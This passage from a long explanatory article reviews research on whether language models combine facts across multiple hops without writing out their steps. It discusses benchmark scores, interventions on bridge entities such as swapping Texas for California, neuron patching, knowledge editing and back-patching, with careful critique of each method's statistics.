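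Rough arithmetic may contribute to this. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add the numbers from six facts, it came within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, although the typical total was nearly 300. In a chain, even a small error makes the final answer wrong, because a model that arrives at 85 instead of 86 will answer "astatine" instead of "radon". The same problem could have contributed to the low scores that Yang and colleagues found on questions whose intermediate answer is a year.

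Bettors were slower to accept the result. A market based on Gao's prediction was still open at 68% in September 2026, nine months after the deadline, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*.

### GPT-6 Astra

The same post compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 new questions. Both models were instructed to answer on the first token. Each gave 540 responses, and OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens in any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

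The most informative questions end with the same steps but start from different places. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version adds a step by describing the previous starting point instead of naming it. The first describes Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, the next describes the Danube as the longest river in Ulm, and the longest describes Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born.

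| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of correct answers over 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so it measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would do on similar ones. With 50 attempts, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The much larger fall from 62% to 20% comes from adding Einstein's birthplace, one of the best-known facts about him, to the chain. Astra could surely give it if asked directly, so the length of the chain seems to be the problem.

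The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. Its author warns that the hop counts may be off by one and that Astra may skip some steps. For example, texts about Ulm often mention the Danube, so Astra may not need a separate lookup to find that the city lies on that river. The questions differ from the number chains used in January, so Astra's four or five hops can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on three-hop chains. Still, no model in the January test scored clearly above chance on four hops, while Astra answered the Belgrade question, which takes about four, correctly 20 times out of 20. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before answering, and the author suspects that this gives it more chances to retrieve facts.

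### When the prompt contains the facts

All these tests require a model to recall facts as well as combine them. When the prompt supplies the facts, the recent models tested in *ImplicitHop* rarely fail. Balesni and colleagues also found that models can combine invented facts when the prompt supplies them.

Small models that have only learned to predict text do far worse. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and tested them on what may be the simplest two-hop question. Three sentences state the birth years of three people, and three more say that other people were born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of one of these other people. For example, if Ben was born in 1987 and Anna was born in the same year as Ben, the answer for Anna is 1987.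 The text supplies all the facts the model needs, and choosing one of the three years at random would be correct 33.3% of the time.

Nearly all the models scored within 5 percentage points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{3}$$

An accuracy of 50% then corresponds to s = 0.25, so these transformers followed the link about a quarter of the time. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences. Changing the wording, the answer format or the attribute, such as from birth years to cities, made no real difference.

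When a similar prompt directly stated the birth year of the person in question, every model was right at least 99% of the time, so the models could read the sentences. Memory isn't the obstacle either, because the two-hop prompt is only about 100 tokens long. The models had learned to find a fact in the prompt but not to use it to find another.

The researcher who built the number chains gave Opus 4.5 a comparable task with larger tables. For each hop, the prompt listed every possible input with its answer, such as a list of years with the physics laureate for each. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse on two hops than Opus 4, which scored 31% even with filler. The tables reduce each hop to finding an exact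 match in a list, which is easier than most reasoning, but the task still requires following a chain, which Allen-Zhu's models failed to do.

These results are compatible, since the models differ in their training and probably also greatly in size. Allen-Zhu tested models before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which often includes many worked problems. Together, the two results suggest that a transformer can learn to follow a link between two stated facts, but that a model with 8 billion parameters barely learns to do so from a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

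The newest models handle much longer chains of this kind. *Think Fast*, a collection of tests for reasoning without written steps, includes a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 answered 63% of the task's 1,000 questions correctly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra answered all of them correctly without filler.

For strong models, most of the difficulty seems to be in recalling facts partway through a chain. Attention can look up a fact in the prompt at any layer, but the layers that store a fact may run before the model has worked out which fact it needs. This explanation fits the scores well, but so would the simpler one that stored facts are harder to retrieve when the question mentions them indirectly.

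### Different routes to the same answer

The scores on number chains are strong evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps. Guessing would score less than 5%, and an association leading directly from Tesla to radon seems unlikely. A model that gets 46% of such questions right without filler must be using both facts in most of those cases. It is probably also combining them for the first time, since hardly anyone has reason to write about the element whose atomic number matches Tesla's age at death. But models don't do this reliably. Even with filler, Gemini 3 Pro fails on 40% of two-hop questions, and it probably knows the facts for most of them.

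However, an answer can depend on both facts even if the model did not first find 86 and then look up element 86. Other processes could produce the same output. The model may process several ages at once, retrieve an element for each, and output the element with the most support. It may represent Tesla's age at death in a form that leads to radon but that no one would recognize as a number. When the prompt contains all the facts, it could also work backwards. In Allen-Zhu's task, a model could start from each of the three birth years, find the person born in that year, and then check which of the three people is linked to the person in the question.

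Wrong answers are often no easier to interpret. "Astatine" would suggest that the model got Tesla's age wrong by one year. But if it answers "gold", it may have recalled the wrong age, recalled the right age too late to use it, or ignored Tesla and named a familiar element.

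## Evidence that the bridge entity forms and affects the answer

To test whether a model reaches "Yoko Ono" through John Lennon, researchers look for a representation of Lennon forming inside the network as it processes the question, and they alter that representation to see whether the answer changes.

### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether the bridge entity forms and whether it affects the answer. This study preceded the SOCRATES dataset and has the same lead author. It used 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types, such as asking for the mother of a song's singer, and three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

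For the first hop, they measured how close the model is to naming the bridge entity just after the question has described it. In the running example, that is the last token of "the performer of *Imagine*". They applied the logit lens to the hidden state there and took the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}_\ell(e_2) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)_{\text{first token of } e_2}$$

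Here h is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output, and W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for every token.

A single score means little because "John" is a common token. So they altered each question to no longer describe the bridge entity, and checked whether the original scored higher. One alteration replaces the song, as in "The spouse of the performer of *Born to Run* is". The other keeps the song and replaces the relation, as in "The spouse of a plagiarist of *Imagine* is". The second is needed because any mention of *Imagine* might make "John" more likely, even if the model has not identified the performer. If the description made no difference, the original question would score higher about half the time.

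For the second hop, they asked whether the model answers the two-hop question more like "The spouse of John Lennon is" when "Lennon" is stronger in its hidden state. To compare the two prompts, they used a consistency score,

$$\mathrm{Cnst} = -\tfrac{1}{2} H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p_1, p_2)$$

where p₂ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop and the single-hop prompt, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when both prompts make the same tokens likely. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer. If a model wrongly believes that Lennon married someone else, it can still score well by giving that person's name both times.

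They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises recall of the bridge entity fastest:

$$\hat h_\ell(\alpha) = h_\ell + \alpha \, \nabla_{h_\ell} \mathrm{EntRec}_\ell$$

The test succeeds if consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. Chance is again 50%, confirmed with a randomly initialized model. The table gives the highest success rate of any layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
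|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, replacing the entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, replacing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is substantial and gets stronger as models get larger, while the evidence for the second hop is moderate and does not. In the 70B model, the first-hop rate was above 80% for 34 of the 52 question types when the entity changed and for 38 when the relation changed, but the second-hop rate was above 80% for only 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger GPT-3 models. On this explanation, larger models would get better at working out who performed *Imagine* without getting better at using the result.

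Both tests succeeded on the same question up to 46% of the time in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. Luck could account for more than half of that figure, so it isn't a measure of how often the model combined facts. If success on one hop were independent of success on the other, the separate rates would predict that both succeed on about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of the questions, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

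The rates differed greatly between types of question. For up to 12 of the 52 types, the rate for both hops together was above 64%. That threshold is 80% squared, so the 80% applies to each hop, although the abstract says the model takes the two-hop route in more than 80% of the prompts. One of the most reliable types asked for the national anthem of the country led by a particular president. Its combined rate was between 66% and 82% in all three models.

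Another weakness of the second-hop test is that it records only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a new answer. The test can show that "Lennon" has some influence on the model's output, but not that the influence is strong enough to matter.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A larger intervention can change the answer itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

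They first built a replacement model that imitates the original but is easier to interpret. It replaces the original's MLP neurons with 30 million features, each of which is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the replacement model uses the original's attention patterns and adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

From this they computed an attribution graph, which traces how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They dropped the weak contributions and manually grouped the remaining features by meaning. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that does not go through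 Texas, so the model apparently used two routes at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

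They then ran the analysis on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other substitutions also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

Nothing in the sentence about Dallas leads to Sacramento, so the model must have taken California from its hidden states and looked up the capital. If "Texas" had been a by-product of reading "Dallas", with no effect on the answer, replacing it would have left the answer as "Austin". Decoding the hidden states could not have shown whether "Texas" affected the answer, since it would be readable either way.

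The swap shows that the model can find a capital from an internal representation of a state, and that this route has enough influence to determine the answer. It does not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin was still there during the experiment, and the California features overpowered it. But the experimenters chose how strongly to activate those features, so the features might have overpowered the shortcut even if it normally contributes more than the Texas route.

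The Dallas example also doesn't show how often a bridge entity forms and affects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are selected successes. The method might have failed on the other prompts because it missed something or because the model had no clear intermediate step. If the model often had no such step, the selected successes could overstate how common bridge entities are. Dallas is also an easy case, since a model has probably read about Texas and its capital very often.

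### Swapping the bridge in more questions

Later studies ran the experiment on sets of questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the computation for 50 state-capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a replacement model. It found small groups of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the output.

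Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced a tool that makes such swaps much easier. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's output at that position or later. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives a direction in the hidden state for each word, which tends to make the model say that word at some point. Researchers can use these directions to check whether a word is present in a hidden state, or to replace one word with another.

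The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, the answer changed to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

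The direction for "ant" may already contain a little of "6", since the two go together. Swapping in "ant" could then insert the answer directly, without the model having to look anything up. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", at different depths. If the animal swap worked only by inserting the number, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Instead, the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the number swap.

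They also removed such representations without replacing them. At each position, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU barely changed. This suggests that the model relies on unspoken intermediate concepts, but not only for two-hop questions, because it also did much worse at translation, summaries and ordinary trivia. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its hidden states.

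The Dallas question itself got a closer look in an open model. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked Google's Gemma-3-4B-it for the capitals of the states containing 46 US cities and of the countries containing 51 cities around the world. The model answered 25 and 30 of them correctly, and they used only these for their interventions. To replace one word with another, they first measured how much of the old word the hidden state h contains. This amount, c, is the dot product of h with the old word's direction. They then changed the hidden state to

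$$h_{\text{new}} = h - c\,d_{\text{old}} + s\,|c|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

where the two d's are the words' directions, scaled to length one. The second term removes whatever the hidden state contains of "Texas", and the third adds s times as much "California". They set s to 4. The table shows how often the model then gave the capital of the new state or country.

| What the edit replaced | US cities | World cities |
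|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| The same, with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| The city, at the city's name | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random changes never had this effect. At the city's name, replacing "Texas" with "California" worked better than replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland", even though the sentence mentions Dallas and not Texas. The model therefore seems to look up the capital from the state it inferred, not from the city. Copying the entire hidden state from the Oakland sentence worked about as often as the swap, so the high success rates do not depend on exaggerating "California" fourfold.

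Only the swap at "Dallas" changed the capital, although "Texas" is readable both there and at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Decoding alone would have suggested that either position could be the source of "Austin". For cities outside the US, it would have suggested a memorized link from city to capital, because the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did. Yet swapping the country changed the answer in 98% of these cases.

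The result at the last token is less clear than the table suggests. When Zahedi and colleagues made the swap there in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "California". They conclude that the model does not use the copy of "Texas" at the last token. They are probably right, but the swap is not a clean test because it acted on what the model was about to say, which could have hidden any effect on the lookup.

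The difference between the first two rows suggests that the moderate second-hop results reported earlier for Llama 2 may be partly due to an ineffective nudge. Yang and colleagues defined recall of the bridge entity with the logit lens, so their nudge strengthened "Lennon" roughly along its logit-lens direction. In Gemma, intervening along directions of this kind rarely redirected the answer, even though the model clearly used the bridge entity. It is hard to know how much this explains, because the models differ and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a tiny change rather than a full replacement.

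Selection probably explains some of the difference as well. Yang and colleagues included questions whether or not the model could answer them, while Zahedi and colleagues swapped the bridge entity only in questions that Gemma got right. The 92% success rate on those questions therefore does not cover the 21 US cities for which the model failed. In most of its errors, Gemma either answered with the state or country, such as "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich, or repeated the city. The state and country answers suggest that the bridge entity had formed but the second hop was missing.

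### Stopping a model halfway

Researchers can also produce this kind of error on purpose. The best-known example is in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that most neurons in language models have one main function, so researchers can study them directly without building a replacement model.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* includes a demonstration in which the open model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Scar kills the father of the main character, Simba, so Simba is the bridge entity. The researchers used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to the film. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" was then 24%, compared with 91% when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

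*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for the same effect in the three small models described earlier, which could recall nearly all the single facts in 20 two-hop chains but answered only about half of the combined questions. For each model, it kept the 10 or 11 chains that the model could answer with some confidence, and it selected 12 neurons per chain. At the last token of the two-hop question, it set these neurons to the values they have when the model answers only the first-hop question, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"

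Patching 12 selected neurons made the answer begin with the bridge entity in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For example, Qwen answered "France" instead of "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Fewer than 12 selected neurons were often enough: in the *Lion King* chain, it took 4 in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

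The small number of neurons suggests that these models are often close to giving the bridge entity as their answer, which fits the errors they make without any intervention. But this result is weaker evidence for composition than the Dallas swap. The inserted values come from a question whose answer is "Simba", at the position just before the model outputs that answer, so they may simply carry the output over. The model can output "Simba" without performing a second hop, whereas it has to complete the second hop to turn "California" into "Sacramento".

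Part of the effect did not depend on the matching bridge entity. When the 12 neurons received values from an unrelated two-hop question, the correct answer typically lost 85% to 92% of its lead over the bridge entity. The patch therefore works partly by disrupting the correct answer, which leaves the bridge entity as the next best candidate.

Another experiment in the same study shows why random neurons are not a sufficient control. A still smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose between two capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, the selected neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and exchanging their values between questions changed almost nothing. These neurons helped the model answer, but showed no sign of carrying information about any particular country.

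The same doubt applies to the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B. The comparison with random neurons shows that they matter for the riddle, but not what they encode. Such groups also aren't necessarily unique. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together were enough to make the small models prefer the bridge entity, the 12 included two smaller, non-overlapping sets that were each enough on their own. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer, but that pattern was noticed only after some of the results had been seen.

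### Changing a stored fact

All these interventions last for a single run. Knowledge editing instead changes a model's weights, so its answer to a question changes permanently. This allows another test of composition. Suppose a model is edited to name Bruce Springsteen as the performer of *Imagine*. It should now answer the two-hop question with Patti Scialfa if it goes through the performer, but still with Yoko Ono if it goes directly from the song.

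Yang and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 which found that edits to single facts mostly do not carry over to other facts that depend on them. One of these, by Zhong and colleagues, introduced the MQuAKE benchmark. If a model recalls complex facts whole instead of inferring them from simpler ones, developers who correct a simple fact would also have to correct separately every complex fact that depends on it.

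Successful swaps and failed edits could both occur in a model that composes facts, even though they seem to contradict each other. A swap changes which entity the second lookup starts from, so it works no matter where the model has stored the second fact. An edit changes a fact in particular weights, usually ones chosen because they affect the answer to a single-hop question. If the model has a second copy of the fact about Lennon's marriage in later layers and uses that copy for the two-hop question, an edit could change the answer to "The spouse of John Lennon is" without changing the two-hop answer.

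A successful edit would be easier to interpret than a failed one. A model is unlikely to associate "Patti Scialfa" with *Imagine* directly, so that answer would have to come from combining the edited fact with the fact about Springsteen's marriage. If the answer remains "Yoko Ono", the model may have used a shortcut or a copy of the original fact that the edit missed.

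## Whether the bridge entity forms too late

When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing its internal representation of "Texas" with "California" can make it answer "Sacramento". Yet models get many two-hop questions wrong even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues argue that the bridge entity often forms too late in such cases. If the question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, the hidden states may represent John Lennon only after the layers that store whom he married.

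### From the song to the spouse

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answers correctly with questions that it gets wrong even though it knows both facts. They first built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they then removed the questions that it could answer by a shortcut, which they tested for by leaving out part of each question. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" if the model completed either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono". This removed between 10,000 and 12,000 questions for each of the LLaMA models. This filter would miss shortcuts that need the full wording.

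They used four LLaMA models from Meta and two older open models called Pythia. A question counted as a success if the model answered the first hop and the two-hop question correctly, and as a failure if it answered both single hops correctly but the two-hop question wrongly. They took at most 100 successes and 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, which left between 351 and 656 questions in each group for the LLaMA models.

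They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine", where the first hop ends, and for the answer at the final "is". The table shows the first layer at which each entity appeared in the model's description, averaged over the questions where it appeared.

| Model | Group | Bridge found at "Imagine" | First layer | Answer found at "is" | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
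| LLaMA 2 7B | Successes | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| | Failures | 42% | 9.1 | 47% | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Successes | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| | Failures | 49% | 7.4 | 33% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Successes | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| | Failures | 47% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Successes | 64% | 27.1 | 87% | 30.7 |
| | Failures | 58% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

Across the six models, the bridge entity appeared in just over 40% to 78% of cases, including failures. So a model that gives the wrong answer has often completed the first hop. More surprisingly, the correct answer appeared at the word "is" in 33% to 65% of the failures.

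Biran and colleagues propose a route with three stages. Early layers form "John Lennon" at "Imagine", middle layers pass it on to "is", and later layers form "Yoko Ono" there. To test the middle stage, they blocked "is" from attending to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at "is". At least one of these methods detected information moving between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

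The order of the stages fits two sequential lookups, but not every question follows it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 258 two-hop questions for which they could decode both the bridge entity and the answer in LLaMA 3 8B. The bridge entity became decodable in an earlier layer on average, but in 37% of the questions the answer became decodable at the last token in an earlier layer than the bridge entity did at the end of e1.

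### Whether failures are later than successes

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should form later when the model fails. It clearly does in LLaMA 3 8B, where the average layer rises from 8.9 to 11.9. The delay is about two layers out of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B and a fifth of a layer in LLaMA 2 7B. There is also a delay in Pythia 12B. But the bridge entity forms slightly earlier in failures in LLaMA 2 13B and in Pythia 6.9B (layer 4.9 instead of 5.4). Biran and colleagues write that the bridge entity generally forms later in failures. That is true of four of the six models, but it is weak support for an explanation meant to cover all six.

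The averages are also less precise than they look. Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state into every layer of the second prompt's run, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a hit if Lennon appeared in even one continuation. In a 32-layer model, each hidden state gets almost 100 chances, so some of the early hits may be accidental, particularly when the bridge entity is a country whose name appears often in model output.

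Liu and colleagues warn about this problem in early layers. When they kept only the continuations most similar to the question, the average layer for the bridge entity in LLaMA 3 8B moved from 4.6 to 6.3. That shift is larger than the difference between successes and failures in LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The successes and failures also involve different questions, so some of the difference may come from what the questions are about.

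However, even identical averages would not refute the explanation. The bridge entity has to form before the last layer that stores the second fact, and that layer may differ from fact to fact. For example, Lennon and Springsteen could be the bridge entities in two different questions and both form at layer 9. If the model stores Lennon's marriage only in layer 7 but Springsteen's in both layer 7 and layer 20, it will fail on the Lennon question and can succeed on the Springsteen one. A proper test would locate the second fact for each question, which Biran and colleagues did not do.

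In the failures, the last token may also collect its information too early, before the bridge entity, such as Lennon, has formed. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, information moving from "Imagine" to "is" was first detected at layer 7.5 on average, several layers before the bridge entity became decodable. In the successes, it was first detected at layer 10.2, after the bridge entity became decodable. Five of the six models showed earlier movement in the failures. But the criteria differed. In the successes, blocking attention counted only if it made the answer wrong, while in the failures any change in the text counted. The looser criterion would tend to detect movement earlier even if nothing in the model differed.

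In other failures, the correct answer was decodable at "is". If "Yoko Ono" had formed there, the later layers evidently had the fact about the marriage, and the model failed for some other reason. But Patchscopes may have created some of these cases, because it passes a late hidden state through the early layers again, and they could complete the lookup even if that state contained only "Lennon" and "spouse".

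### Sending a hidden state back

Biran and colleagues turned this extra pass into an experiment, which they call back-patching. If the early layers store a fact that the later ones lack, then returning a late hidden state to an early layer should let the model use it. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the two-hop question and save the hidden state at one position after some layer ℓₛ.
2. Run the same question again, and at an earlier layer ℓₜ replace the hidden state at that position with the saved one.
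3. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers in which ℓₜ comes before ℓₛ. The question counts as repaired if any pair gives the correct answer.

In the example from the beginning, Lennon forms at layer 20 but only layer 10 stores his marriage. Copying the hidden state from layer 20 to layer 8 sends "Lennon" through layer 10, so the model now has a chance to find Yoko Ono. The method doesn't require the researcher to know that Lennon is the bridge entity, and it changes no weights. It does give the model more computation. In a network with L layers, the information in the copied state can pass through

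$$\ell_s + (L - \ell_t) = L + (\ell_s - \ell_t)$$

layers, which is 44 instead of 32 in this example.

The table shows the share of failures that back-patching repaired at each position.

| Model | Patching "Imagine" | Patching "is" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

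In the LLaMA models, patching the last token worked better than patching the position where the bridge entity first forms, though the difference is large only in LLaMA 3 8B. In the Pythia models, patching the bridge entity's position worked better. Biran and colleagues suggest that the LLaMA models may more often go wrong at the last position. If so, Lennon may form early enough at "Imagine" but reach "is" too late, or the second lookup may start at "is" and have too few layers left to finish.

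Successful patches at "is" mostly went from late layers to early ones, while most of those at "Imagine" started from fairly early layers, around where the bridge entity forms. This also suggests that different things go wrong at the two positions. A patch from layer 8 to layer 4 at "Imagine" may help the model finish the first hop rather than let it use a completed bridge entity to look up a second fact.

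After back-patching, 100% of the originally correct answers still counted as correct, which is weak evidence that the method did no harm. The counting rule almost guarantees this figure, because an answer counts as correct if even one pair of layers preserves it, and some patches change very little. Most of the other pairs could ruin the answer without affecting the figure.

### How much could be luck

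The repair rates have the same problem. They count the best of many attempts, and the researcher has to know the correct answer to recognize which attempt worked. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 possible pairs. If each pair had a chance q of producing the right answer by accident, and the attempts were independent, the share of repaired questions would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^{L(L-1)/2}$$

A model with 32 layers has 496 layer pairs. If each pair had only a 0.1% chance of repairing a failure by accident, trying them all would repair about 39% of the failures, the share Biran and colleagues found for LLaMA 3 8B when they patched "Imagine". A model with 80 layers has 3,160 pairs, so a chance below 0.03% per pair would be enough to reach the 57% found for the 70B model.

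The attempts are not fully independent. Copying layer 20 to layer 8 probably has much the same effect as copying layer 21 to layer 8, so there are fewer than 496 distinct attempts, and luck would repair fewer questions than the formula implies. But if "Yoko Ono" is already the second most probable answer, any disturbance that weakens the leading answer could put it first, so an accidental success is more likely than it may seem.

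The obvious control would be to insert hidden states from unrelated questions, again trying every pair and counting the best. Biran and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendix. The clustering of successful pairs doesn't replace one, because the effects of random disturbances would also vary by layer. For example, a patch close to the output has little remaining computation to change.

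Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, point out that back-patching works only if the researcher selects the best pair of layers for each question. They tested a related method and included the kind of control missing from the back-patching experiments. They studied two models that pass each token through the same layers four times, using prompts that supplied all the facts, such as who has which box and what color is in it. Attention queries determine which tokens a position draws information from. Mu and Wang took the last token's queries from the third pass and inserted them into the first. In the two models, this corrected 90% and 97% of the answers that had been wrong after the first pass and right after the third. Queries from other questions corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colors.

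So a control can distinguish a real repair from an accidental one, and in these models the repair was real. But in two ordinary transformers, inserting queries from deeper layers gained only 1.7 percentage points in one and at most 8.9 in the other. We can't infer from these gains how back-patching would have compared with a control, because it copies the whole hidden state, not just the queries. Questions with all the facts in the prompt also don't depend on which layer stores a fact.

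Choosing the layers beforehand also avoids counting the best of many attempts. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaMA 2 7B, always copying from layer 15 to layer 8. A classifier trained to choose the positions selected nearly all of them. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% for chain of thought.

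This is a gain of about 5 percentage points, which would mean correcting about 6% of the wrong answers if no correct answers were lost. For the same model, Biran and colleagues corrected about 41% by choosing the best pair for each question. The questions must account for some of the difference, because Jan and colleagues did not check whether the model knew both facts. A single fixed rule still got more than halfway to the accuracy of chain of thought, so the extra pass seems to help with some questions.

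Biran and colleagues call the method a way to analyze models, not a practical way to answer questions, because no one knows in advance which pair of layers will work. They expect chain of thought to be far more effective if accuracy is the only goal. They also regard their decoding methods as approximations, which they believe give lower bounds. They expect other routes to exist besides the one they describe, and they did not trace how the model brings in the relations, such as "spouse".

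Even a repair that isn't due to luck could have another explanation. Liu and colleagues think that models often recall candidate answers from the wording of the question without first completing every hop. On this view, patching a late hidden state into an early layer helps because it strengthens the recall of "Yoko Ono" there, whether or not the state contains "Lennon". Back-patching at the last token can't distinguish this from a second lookup that starts from Lennon, because a late state at that position may contain both the bridge entity and part of the answer.

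### A first hop that really is late

Models that answer questions about pictures provide better evidence that lateness can cause failures. For these models, recognizing what a picture shows is the first hop, and recalling a fact about it is the second. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 such models on factual questions, using only pictures whose subject the model could name. Eleven of the models were less accurate when given a picture than when given the subject's name in text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19%, while the text model it is based on scored 30%.

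They then trained classifiers to recognize the pictured entity from the hidden states of five models. In the three LLaVA models, which lost the most accuracy, the classifiers did badly in early layers and improved sharply only in the middle or later ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or none, the classifiers did well from the early layers onward. This difference between the models is much clearer than the difference between successes and failures in the text-only study.

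Venhoff and colleagues also tried to repair the LLaVA models. They had the text model read the entity's name, saved the outputs of its early MLPs, and inserted them into the early layers of the picture model. This repaired 35% of the failures on average. Inserting them at a random position repaired 16%, and back-patching a fixed block of layers repaired 13%.

The last figure is far below the rates that Biran and colleagues reported, perhaps because Venhoff and colleagues did not search for the best pair for each question. The randomly placed insertions still contained information about the right entity, so the comparison with 16% doesn't show that back-patching is worthless. The 35% supports the idea that these models lack something the early layers normally contribute. Pictures may be a special case, because a language model's early layers were trained on text and pictures are an unfamiliar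 kind of input.

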